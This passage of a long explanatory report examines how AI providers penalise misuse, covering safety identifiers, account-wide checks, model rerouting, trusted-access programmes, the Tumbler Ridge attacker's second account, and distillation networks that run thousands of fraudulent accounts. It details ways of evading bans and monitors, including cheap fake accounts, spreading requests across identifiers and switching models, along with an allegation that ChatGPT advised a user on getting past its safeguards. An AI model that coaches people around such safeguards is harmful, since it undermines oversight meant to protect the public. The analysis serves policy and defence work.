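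### How safety identifiers single out one user

A safety identifier is a stable code that a developer creates for each end user and attaches to that user's requests to OpenAI. If one of a homework app's 10,000 students keeps asking how to make a toxin, OpenAI can use the code to block that student and leave the other 9,999 alone. Without it, OpenAI would see a single customer making dangerous requests and could restrict only the whole app.

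The code can hide the student's identity. OpenAI recommends hashing an email address or internal user number, which means running it through a formula that always turns the same input into the same string of characters. OpenAI can then recognise that two requests came from the same user without learning the address.

OpenAI recommends that developers send identifiers but does not require it. An identifier sent with a text request does not carry over to the separate interfaces for images and live conversation, so the developer must send it again with every image request and at the start of each live session. If the homework app sends the identifier with text requests but not with image requests, OpenAI cannot connect the student's image requests to the earlier text requests.

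The system also depends on developers giving each person only one identifier. If an app creates identifiers by hashing email addresses, a blocked student who registers with a new address gets a new identifier and appears to OpenAI as a different user. OpenAI warns developers that its blocks work only if developers stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If an app accepts unverified email addresses, a blocked user can get around the block in a minute or two.

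Some developers may be the misusers themselves. A fraudster with an API account can invent any number of end-user identifiers, spread suspicious requests among them and abandon each one when OpenAI blocks it. If OpenAI penalised only identifiers, the organisation would never get beyond a first offence. OpenAI avoids this by also counting repeated violations against the organisation.

### Does punishing the organisation make it police its users?

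An organisation that may lose its access to OpenAI's models because of one user has a reason to monitor its users, and it may be better able to do so than OpenAI. The developer of a homework app, for example, knows when a student registered, how they paid and perhaps which school they attend, while OpenAI sees only the requests and a code that stands for the student.

This reason is stronger the more likely the developer thinks the penalty is. Suppose losing the model would cost the app $200,000 and better checks on users would cost $5,000 a month. The checks are worth paying for only if they reduce the monthly chance of losing the model by more than 2.5 percentage points. A developer who has never heard of OpenAI cutting anyone off may reasonably think the risk is smaller than that. Nagin's point about certainty applies to companies as well as people. OpenAI could make its threat more credible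 by publishing how many organisations it restricts and why.

Safety identifiers change this calculation because they make one user's misuse less likely to disrupt the whole organisation, which is partly why OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them. They are also cheap, so developers have good reason to adopt them. But once a developer has adopted them, it is less likely to lose access to the model and so has less reason to pay for its own checks. OpenAI then does most of the policing, with better information than before.

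That may be an acceptable exchange. OpenAI has classifiers for weapons and hacking that a small homework app could not build, and developers can arrange to receive its warnings and deactivation notices for individual identifiers. The developer's main job is then to keep blocked users out. OpenAI could best encourage this by treating an organisation more severely when blocked users keep returning than when a new user breaks a rule for the first time. Its published rules refer only to repeated violations by the organisation and do not make this distinction.

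Collective penalties also affect people who have done nothing wrong. If the homework app loses the model, all its students lose their tutor because of a stranger's misuse. Students cannot see each other's sessions, so any benefit of the penalty has to come from the developer.

### Extra checks on a whole account

In June 2026 OpenAI described a measure for its GPT-5.6 models that was milder than a suspension but affected the whole account. If an account had recently made many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI could run an extra automated check on every request from that account to two of the models, Sol and Terra, on any subject. Someone who had been testing a company's defences might then have to wait for a check even when asking for a recipe.

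OpenAI said that once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, these checks could apply across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Flagged activity in one product could slow requests in the other. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them. This resembles strike expiry, except that the checks ended only if the account stayed free of risky activity, and the user could not know the exact end date.

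The checks were useful as a first response because they increased the chance of catching the next violation but only delayed answers for innocent users. OpenAI also did not need to decide that anyone had broken a rule, since it told users that the notices were not findings of a violation.

Delays hinder automated misuse more than manual misuse. If each check took three seconds, a person asking ten questions would wait half a minute in total, but an agent making 2,000 requests in sequence would wait an hour and forty minutes. The checks would slow legitimate agents too. A security tester whose ordinary work raised flags every day might never have escaped them, because each day's work could have extended them.

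The user could sometimes avoid the wait by sending the request to Luna, a faster but less capable version of GPT-5.6 that did not use these checks. This made sense if Luna was too weak to help with the attacks OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI added that switching models did not bypass its other safeguards.

OpenAI may have abandoned the account-wide checks, or it may have kept them and stopped describing them. By the end of July, OpenAI's updated *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described only checks on some requests and no longer mentioned recent account activity, links between products or the option to use Luna.

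In *Cyber Safety*, written for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it intended to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. A request-level check assesses each request on its own, so a security tester's request for a recipe would pass without delay. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI at first did the opposite and extended checks to every request from a flagged account. Abandoning those checks would fit the earlier plan.

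Account-level checks burden innocent requests because of what the user did earlier, while request-level checks can miss someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI could check requests individually in ordinary cases and use the account's history when several requests seem related. As of November 2026, its API rules still use history by counting repeated high-risk requests across an organisation.

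### Weaker models and Trusted Access

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also used a penalty that limited what users could do without ending their access. When its monitors detected suspicious hacking activity, OpenAI rerouted high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with less hacking ability and so less likely to help with a serious attack.

Rerouting works through incapacitation, and it may cause less displacement than a ban. A user who can still get most of their work done has less reason to open another account or try a competitor, and OpenAI can keep monitoring their requests. But an attacker who notices the change and needs the stronger model has as much reason to leave as after a ban.

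Whether users can tell they have been rerouted depends on the product. OpenAI said that its API logs would show which model was used. Codex at first showed rerouting notices only in a test version of its command-line tool, and OpenAI planned to add them elsewhere. Until then, some users could have received worse answers without knowing why. Unannounced rerouting can still limit harm, but users cannot learn from it which requests to avoid.

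Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who do legitimate security work. Individuals verified their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks partly because joining the programme would not suit everyone.

Unlike waiting for a strike to expire, this route lets users regain the stronger model by proving who they are, even if the same kind of request keeps raising flags. That suits penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems and whose work requires suspicious-looking requests. It is less suitable for hobbyists who have done nothing wrong but don't want to give OpenAI an identity document.

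OpenAI now runs Trusted Access as part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. The programme has two levels, Blue for most security teams and Red for advanced work such as authorised attacks. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, while new applications for Red are open only to organisations. The table shows how often the models refuse security work under the rules OpenAI published at the end of November:

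| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Usually standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
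| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

(In the second row, a Blue user gets fewer refusals if their organisation also has Red approval.)

OpenAI therefore asks for more trust before it relaxes the safeguards on newer or more specialised models. Even after approval, the model refuses no fewer requests until someone turns that setting on. Approved users may not extend their access to customers or other outsiders. According to The Next Web, access also depends on identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings, and from September individual Daybreak accounts had to use a hardware security key, a small physical device that helps protect an account from theft.

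Trusted access gives OpenAI's threat of penalties more force against the people who have it. An ordinary misuser can quickly replace a free account, but a penetration tester who loses Daybreak may have to explain the loss to OpenAI, an employer or a client before getting it back. The programme also creates a more serious risk if OpenAI approves the wrong person or an approved person turns to crime. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* said that Blue access to GPT-5.6 Sol removed the filters that screen security requests, so monitoring has to catch more of what those filters would have stopped.

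### Anthropic's stricter filters

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has described a similar range of measures in less detail. *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) says that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce something like spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the conversation that steer Claude's answer away from harm. In a narrower set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering. It may also warn users and, in severe cases, close their accounts. Its terms also allow suspensions.

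The most clearly graduated of these measures is what Anthropic's help pages call enhanced safety filters. The company can temporarily make its detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and return it to normal after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI's account-wide checks worked in much the same way, but they added checking time instead of making the filter stricter.

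A stricter filter can be reasonable for someone with a record of violations even if it would wrongly block too many requests from everyone else. Suppose a strict setting catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. If one in 1,000 requests from ordinary users is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. The filter blocks 95 of these along with 1,998 harmless requests, so fewer than one block in 20 is correct. If one in 20 requests from repeat violators is harmful, the same setting blocks 4,750 harmful requests and 1,900 harmless ones out of 100,000, so about seven blocks in ten are correct.

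The calculation no longer holds if the flags on record are mistakes. A nurse who often asks about overdoses might collect several false flags, get a stricter filter as a result, and then collect more. If those new flags counted as violations, the nurse would not get the ordinary filter back. A person should therefore check at least some of the earlier flags before the company tightens the filter.

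When Anthropic steers an answer by adding instructions, the user may not realise it and may think that Claude is bad at the task. Like hiding a comment on Facebook, steering an answer will probably not discourage the next attempt unless Anthropic also sends a warning.

### Google can close more than Gemini

In its 2025 usage policies for developers using its Gemini models, Google listed four responses to misuse: contact by email, temporary limits on use, temporary suspension and permanent closure. It described closure as a last resort and a response to serious violations. Closure can extend to other Google services, so a misuser can lose a whole Google account.

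An ordinary person who loses a Google account may lose years of email, photographs and documents, as well as the address they use to sign in to other websites. Few people would risk this for a forbidden answer if they knew about the rule and thought Google would catch them. The penalty also makes evasion harder for anyone who depends on an established account.

Professional fraudsters can avoid most of this loss by using a Google account with nothing else in it. The penalty is therefore harsher for people who depend most on Google than for people who planned to misuse Gemini from the start, which is the reverse of what a good penalty would do. It also makes a mistaken closure especially harmful. Google would lose little protection if it removed only Gemini in most cases and closed the whole account only for people who had also misused its other services or whose violations were extremely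 serious.

### What users know about their own record

OpenAI's rules on penalties are much vaguer than YouTube's. YouTube users can learn how many strikes they have, when those strikes expire and what penalty the next one will bring. OpenAI's rules refer to repeated violations, several ended conversations and certain thresholds, but give no numbers. An ordinary ChatGPT user who has received a warning cannot tell from these rules whether they will lose their account after one more violation, or whether the first violation will eventually stop counting.

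A company may have a good reason to keep the numbers vague. If OpenAI announced that it suspended accounts after five high-risk requests in a week, a careful misuser would make only four. The Integrity Institute warns about this kind of behaviour. But OpenAI could tell a warned user that another violation of the same rule may bring a suspension, and still not reveal how its classifier counts requests.

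A user also needs to know what they did wrong. OpenAI advises people to check their notice for the reason, but this may not help if the notice is too general. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a software developer said they received a warning while working on what they described as an ordinary business application. The reply to their appeal did not identify the prompt, the rule or anything to avoid in future. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had evidence that the developer left out. If the account is accurate, the warning could frighten the developer without teaching them anything.

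A user may not know that they have lost access because of a flag. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues* lists both an ordinary usage limit and a possible violation of its terms as reasons a model may become unavailable. OpenAI tells users to read the accompanying message, which needs to be clear about the reason because someone who thinks they have reached a usage limit will wait and then repeat the same request.

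OpenAI could usually tell users which broad rule and which conversation were at issue without revealing which words a classifier had flagged. It could reserve vaguer notices for suspected professional fraudsters and people asking about weapons.

### Missing reoffence rates

None of the three companies appears to have published a reoffence rate for users it has warned, restricted or suspended, so outsiders cannot tell whether losing access to a model for a week reduces misuse more than a warning does, or how often misuse continues under a new safety identifier. Totals of banned accounts would not be enough to work this out, because they do not include what the owners did next.

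According to Constantin, OpenAI has said it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and it plans a Community Safety Report on violence prevention for early 2027. The report would be much more useful if it included how many people had another conversation ended after a temporary suspension, and how many opened another account while suspended.

OpenAI could also test whether the new suspensions work. It could randomly suspend some users after the third ended conversation and others after the fourth, leaving out anyone who seemed to pose an immediate danger, and compare how often each group returned to the subject over the next three months. For developers, it could compare organisations that check blocked users' new registrations with similar ones that do not.

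## The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had been discussing gun violence. She opened a second account, which the company did not notice, and in February 2026 she killed eight people.

### From the ban to the attack

OpenAI's automated system flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Staff then closed the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

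On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public, and shared it with the police. The company already had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but it had missed her. O'Leary did not explain how the system worked or why it failed.

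OpenAI could also have caught the second account without linking it to the first. If the attacker was discussing violence there too, the classifiers that had flagged her first account could have flagged the new one. In a December court filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused her prompts more than 1,800 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It is unclear how many of these refusals were on the second account. If many were, OpenAI failed partly at ordinary detection, and better account matching would fix only some of the problem.

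### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February, two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. The ministers had threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices (Osman, 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*).

The most important change was to the criteria for referring users to the police. OpenAI had already loosened these some months earlier, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. That is a significant admission, although it is easier to be sure about a borderline case once the outcome is known.

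She also promised that OpenAI would give Canadian police a direct contact, periodically review the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence, and get better at detecting returning users, with priority for the most dangerous.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a ban for violence should now work. Trained staff review the flagged conversation and the user's behaviour over time. If they ban the user, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and take steps to prevent new ones. The user can appeal the ban.

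OpenAI did not say in either document how many returning users it catches, so outsiders cannot tell whether detection has improved. This one failure also doesn't show how well the system worked, because it may have stopped most banned users who tried to return or hardly any.

### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Thirty more people who were at the school during the attack sued on 2 September. British Columbia followed on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

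The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the user a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that others in the company overruled them. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports an allegation that the company rejected the recommendation twice. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT advised her on getting past its safeguards and that she was still using it on the day of the attack.

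OpenAI denies that Altman took part in the decision or that concern for its image influenced it. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. In early December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. A company can choose to do more than the law requires, and OpenAI's own referral rules are now broader than that duty because they do not require the user to name a target.

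On 3 December the judge refused to keep the chat logs fully sealed, but she allowed narrow redactions, including of guidance on making weapons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The court will hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. It has not ruled on OpenAI's liability, and the allegations remain unproven.

### Would an effective ban have prevented the attack?

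Nothing made public so far establishes that keeping the attacker off ChatGPT would have prevented the attack. She took her guns from home, according to The New York Times (2026), and did not need a chatbot to get them. If the plaintiffs are right that ChatGPT encouraged her or helped her plan, losing access to it might have mattered, but she could also have turned to another model.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT updates in autumn 2025 led to more cautious answers, and the attacker wrote that she disliked them and would use a different AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI selected these details for its own defence, and they do not show whether she switched. If she did, the cautious answers drove her to another model without a second ban, and a second ban might have done the same a little sooner.

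### How a service recognises a returning user

A service has to infer from indirect signals that two accounts belong to the same person. Each signal misses some people who return and wrongly matches some who have never had a ban:

| Signal | Why it misses returning users | Whom it may wrongly match |
|---|---|---|
| Email address or phone number | One person can have several | Relatives who share a number, or the next owner of a reassigned one |
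| Payment card | Free accounts do not need one | Family members or colleagues who share a card |
| Network (IP) address | It changes in ordinary use | Everyone in a household, school or office |
| Device or browser | People own several and replace them | Siblings, library users, buyers of used computers |
| Writing and behaviour | The service must first see enough of the new account | People with similar interests or the same homework |
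| Identity document | It works only if the service requires one | Few people, but every user must hand over a document |

A service can combine several weak signals. A shared network address is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger if the new account also appears a day after the ban and its owner returns to the same unusual subject. The service has to choose how similar two accounts must be before it treats them as one person's. Requiring less similarity would stop more banned users from returning, but it would also lock out many innocent people. Roblox required a high degree of similarity, and many people in its trials seem to have kept using other accounts while suspended.

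How sure a service must be that a new account belongs to a banned user depends on what it does after a match. It needs to be nearly certain if it closes the new account automatically. A weaker match may be enough if it only means that a person reviews the next flag sooner, at least when the earlier ban was for planning violence. An innocent user matched by mistake would then lose some privacy but not the account.

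### How accurate is the matching?

The best measurements of ban evasion come from Wikipedia. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) studied 8,551 pairs of accounts. Wikipedia's moderators had verified that each pair belonged to one person, who opened the second account after losing the first.

Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban, so closer monitoring in the first week would have covered at least half of these returns. Some people, however, waited a year or more. The new accounts typically lasted three and a half days, versus 18 days for the old ones, so Wikipedia usually caught people much faster the second time. Still, 31.8% of the new accounts outlasted the old ones.

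These figures probably make detection look better than it is, because the study includes only people whom Wikipedia caught and banned again. Someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose second account went unnoticed, would not appear in it. The study also leaves out people who returned and behaved well.

Niverthi and colleagues trained software to recognise returning users from what they wrote and which pages they edited. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen returning user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other user. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect software would score 1.

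| Task | Comparison group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Predict at the time of a ban whether the person will return | Banned users not known to have returned | 0.78 |
| Recognise a returning user after three edits | Harmless new users | 0.85 |
| Recognise a returning user when the new account faces a ban | Other rule-breakers | 0.90 |

A service with millions of users would find it hard to use a matching method with an AUC of 0.85. As a rough calculation, suppose the suspicion scores of returning banned users and harmless new users follow bell curves of the same width. If the service wrongly flags 1% of harmless new users, it catches only about a fifth of returning banned users. If 1,000 of a million new accounts belonged to banned people, the service would catch about 200 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other accounts.

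The software did much better at finding the old account once it was known that someone had returned. Given about 50 candidates, it ranked the right one first more than nine times in ten. That would help a reviewer who already suspects a new account and wants to know its history. But in the test, the right account was always on the list, and an AI company might have to search far more than 50 banned accounts.

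Human moderators do not seem to be good at spotting ban evaders either, at least without access to technical data. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 figure from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. The true share may be lower, since Reddit can count only the evaders it knows about.

A chatbot provider has some advantages over Wikipedia in detecting ban evasion. It may have a user's phone number or card details, and long private conversations may reveal more about a person than Wikipedia edits do. But comparing new users' conversations with those of banned users would mean keeping the banned users' conversations and analysing those of many innocent people. Niverthi and colleagues warn against punishing anyone purely on suspicion of ban evasion. They want detection software to assist human moderators, and only in egregious cases.

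### Banning or watching

When OpenAI closed the attacker's first account, it ended her access through that account but also its own ability to monitor her use. Leaving the account open would have preserved both. The outcome had the disadvantages of both choices, because she still had ChatGPT through a second account and OpenAI did not know it was serving her.

Monitoring her conversations would have been useful only if OpenAI acted on what it saw. Under the threshold it applied in June 2025, the company would have called the police only if her plans came to look credible and imminent, so staff could have read her conversations for months without reporting her. Meanwhile, OpenAI would have continued to serve someone it thought might be dangerous. The model's answers might have helped or encouraged her, and its refusals might have driven her to a competitor, where OpenAI could not monitor her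 either.

There may be a case for a short delay before closing the account. OpenAI could block all requests about violence, leave the rest of the account working for a few days and have trained staff decide whether to make a referral. Doing this for months would be hard to justify, because it means reading the private conversations of someone who may have done nothing illegal. There is less reason to wait with an ordinary fraudster, because the company already has enough evidence to close the account and nobody's life is at risk.

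A company does not have to choose between the two if it tells the police when it imposes the ban. The police can visit the person, talk to the family and find out whether there are guns in the house, none of which OpenAI can do by reading chats.

In June 2025 OpenAI thought the user was dangerous enough to ban but not dangerous enough to report to the police. The gap between these two thresholds is dangerous because the company can no longer see what users are doing just when it has become worried about them. The looser referral criteria make the gap smaller. OpenAI could also require a second, independent review whenever it bans someone for planning violence and decides not to contact the police.

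### Telling the police

Referring a user to the police carries risks that a ban does not. The police may turn up at the home of a novelist, or of someone in a mental health crisis who was never going to hurt anybody. People who fear this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, so it can't direct them to help. If companies report too many people, the police will have less time for each report.

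It is unclear how many of OpenAI's 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026 the police considered worth pursuing, or how many concerned people who were no danger to anyone.

It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved in Tumbler Ridge. The authorities had dealt with the attacker several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. A report from OpenAI might have added little to what they knew. But police who already have concerns about someone may take a new warning more seriously, so this history does not make OpenAI's decision not to report her easier to defend.

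Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thinks companies should report real safety concerns even when the threat is not imminent. She told The Canadian Press, in a story carried by 620 CKRM, that it is difficult to draft a law that does not send "any possible suspicion" to the police. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, objects that the proposals made since the attack could put private conversations with AI under state surveillance. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review OpenAI users' conversations without their consent.

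On 10 June, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission (Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026)). The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require them to have protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)).

British Columbia had asked for a duty to report violent content to the police, and its attorney general complained that the online safety bill, C-34, lacked one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, a critical commentary, notes that the bill leaves later regulations to determine when a company should contact the police. A separate bill, C-22, would let Canadian police ask a court for authority to request subscriber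 data from foreign companies such as OpenAI, but Global News reports that C-22 does not require companies to report troubling behaviour either.

In early December a House of Commons committee was still studying Bill C-34, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes to the bill. Until Parliament or a court decides otherwise, OpenAI largely sets its own threshold for reporting a user it has banned.

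## Networks of fraudulent accounts and the cost of replacing a banned one

The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened one new account after her ban. Some businesses that resell access to AI models run thousands of accounts at once and replace each one they lose. A ban stops such a business only if a new account costs more than the business can earn from it before the next ban.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

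Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic does not let customers train competing models on Claude's answers without permission, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. By its count, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer.

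| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted to copy | What Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers | Accounts working in step and sharing payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work by agents, coding, computer vision | Hundreds of accounts of several different types |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Nearly half the requests moved to a new Claude model within a day of its release |

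According to Anthropic, the companies got around its restrictions by using resellers, which spread their customers' requests over large numbers of fraudulent accounts, some with Anthropic and some with cloud companies that also offer Claude. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

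Graduated sanctions help a network of fraudulent accounts if they apply to each account separately. If each account were permanently banned only at its third violation, a network of 20,000 accounts could break the rules 40,000 times without losing any. A provider with strong evidence that accounts belong to the same network should count their violations together, much as OpenAI counts violations by an app's users against the developer.

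The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and used the same announcement to argue for limits on China's access to AI chips. It traced the accounts through network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers at the company.

The copying continued after February. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). That is far more exchanges than in the three earlier campaigns combined, even though Anthropic had already announced better detection and stricter checks on some new accounts. These measures may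 have helped, since nobody knows how large the campaign would have been without them, but they did not make copying on this scale impractical.

The June total averages about 26 exchanges per account per day over the 45 days. Plenty of office workers use a chatbot that much, so a per-account request limit would have caught little without also catching many ordinary customers.

### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

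On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory about distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had spread millions of requests across different accounts, models and platforms, partly through cloud companies and other intermediaries that obscure who is sending them.

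The companies also allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In that case some of the misusers were paying customers, so charging for access would not have been enough to keep them out.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they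 were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

The Chinese officials are right that distillation is standard, and it is not in itself illegal, but they did not address the fraudulent accounts. A company distilling its own model does not need 24,000 fake accounts. It is unclear how much the copying matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

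Banning an account does not recover the answers a copier has already collected, and even a small collection can be useful. In a 2024 paper that AsiaOne describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. A copier could collect that many answers through eight accounts if each lasted as long as the average account in the February campaigns. Bans are more likely to hinder a company that needs millions of answers or wants to copy each new model.

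### Why free accounts weaken penalties

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines attacks in which one participant poses as many in a peer-to-peer system, where computers work together with nobody in charge. Such a system might store a file on five computers in case some are faulty or hostile, but this gives no protection if all five are the same computer under different names.

Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one person can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that everyone has about the same computing resources. The system could then give every identity a demanding task at the same moment, and one computer could not finish the tasks for two identities in time. In practice, someone whose machine is ten times as powerful as the others can pass for ten people.

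As a central authority, an AI company is better placed than a peer-to-peer network to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person controls many accounts. But it usually knows only which accounts exist, not who is behind them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls certification by a trusted authority the only approach that could eliminate these attacks completely, but adds that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity. Ensuring this is also the hard part for an AI company.

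In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large population whose members repeatedly meet at random and can either cooperate or cheat. Each person has a record attached to a name, but can erase that record by taking a new name. If everyone trusted newcomers, a cheat could take advantage of one person after another by changing names each time.

The population can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment until they have built a good record. Suppose a person gains $10 by cheating once. If every newcomer loses at least $10 through poor treatment before others trust them, nobody profits by cheating and starting again under a new name. But honest newcomers bear this loss too. Friedman and Resnick proved that when people can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement produces significantly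 more cooperation than this one.

They also considered charging an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers at once but shuts out those who cannot afford it or would gain little from joining. Another option is to give each person one free name that they cannot replace. The first two arrangements burden everyone who joins, and the last requires a way to tell people apart.

For a chatbot, paying dues could mean low usage limits, weaker models or stricter filters during an account's first weeks. Stricter filters and weaker models make sense where a single answer could do harm. Usage limits would do less against copying. If Anthropic had limited every account to 20 exchanges a day, the operators it accused in June could have kept up their pace with about 32,000 accounts instead of 25,000, while many honest new customers would have reached the limit by midday.

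### What a ban adds to the cost of each exchange

If an account costs *c* dollars and a network gets *n* exchanges out of it before a ban, replacing accounts adds *c*/*n* dollars per exchange to whatever the provider charges for use.

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If each account cost $5, which is an assumption, replacing them would have added about three quarters of a cent to each exchange. All 24,000 accounts would have cost $120,000, a small sum for a company that trains large AI models. At the same price, accounts would have added less than half a cent per exchange in the campaign Anthropic reported in June.

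The average of 670 exchanges per account does not measure how many exchanges an account made before Anthropic banned it, because some accounts may still have been open when Anthropic counted them and others may have lasted for only a handful of requests. The average also varied widely between campaigns. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, which is an average of more than 3,400 each if there were fewer than 1,000 accounts. Resellers could spread the cost of an account over their other customers.

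The price of a fake account is easier to study, because vendors advertise it. Many online services text new users a code to check that they have a phone, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell the use of numbers that can receive the code. Researchers at Cambridge track these prices for more than 500 services, according to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial."

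These prices cover only phone verification. A working paid account with an AI company may also need a payment card, an email address and a network connection that looks like an ordinary customer's, so it probably costs more. Some verifications also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At $0.26 an attempt, a buyer who had to pay for failures would spend about $1.24 per verified account with the first vendor and $0.29 with the second.

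Accounts that a service already trusts can cost much more. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, research by the internet security company DomainTools, found high-trust Google advertising accounts on sale for £5 to €300. If an AI company gave its older accounts more freedom, vendors would probably sell those too, but at a price that reflected the weeks or months of good conduct needed to earn that freedom.

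The following figures show how much a ban adds to each exchange at different prices, depending on how soon it comes:
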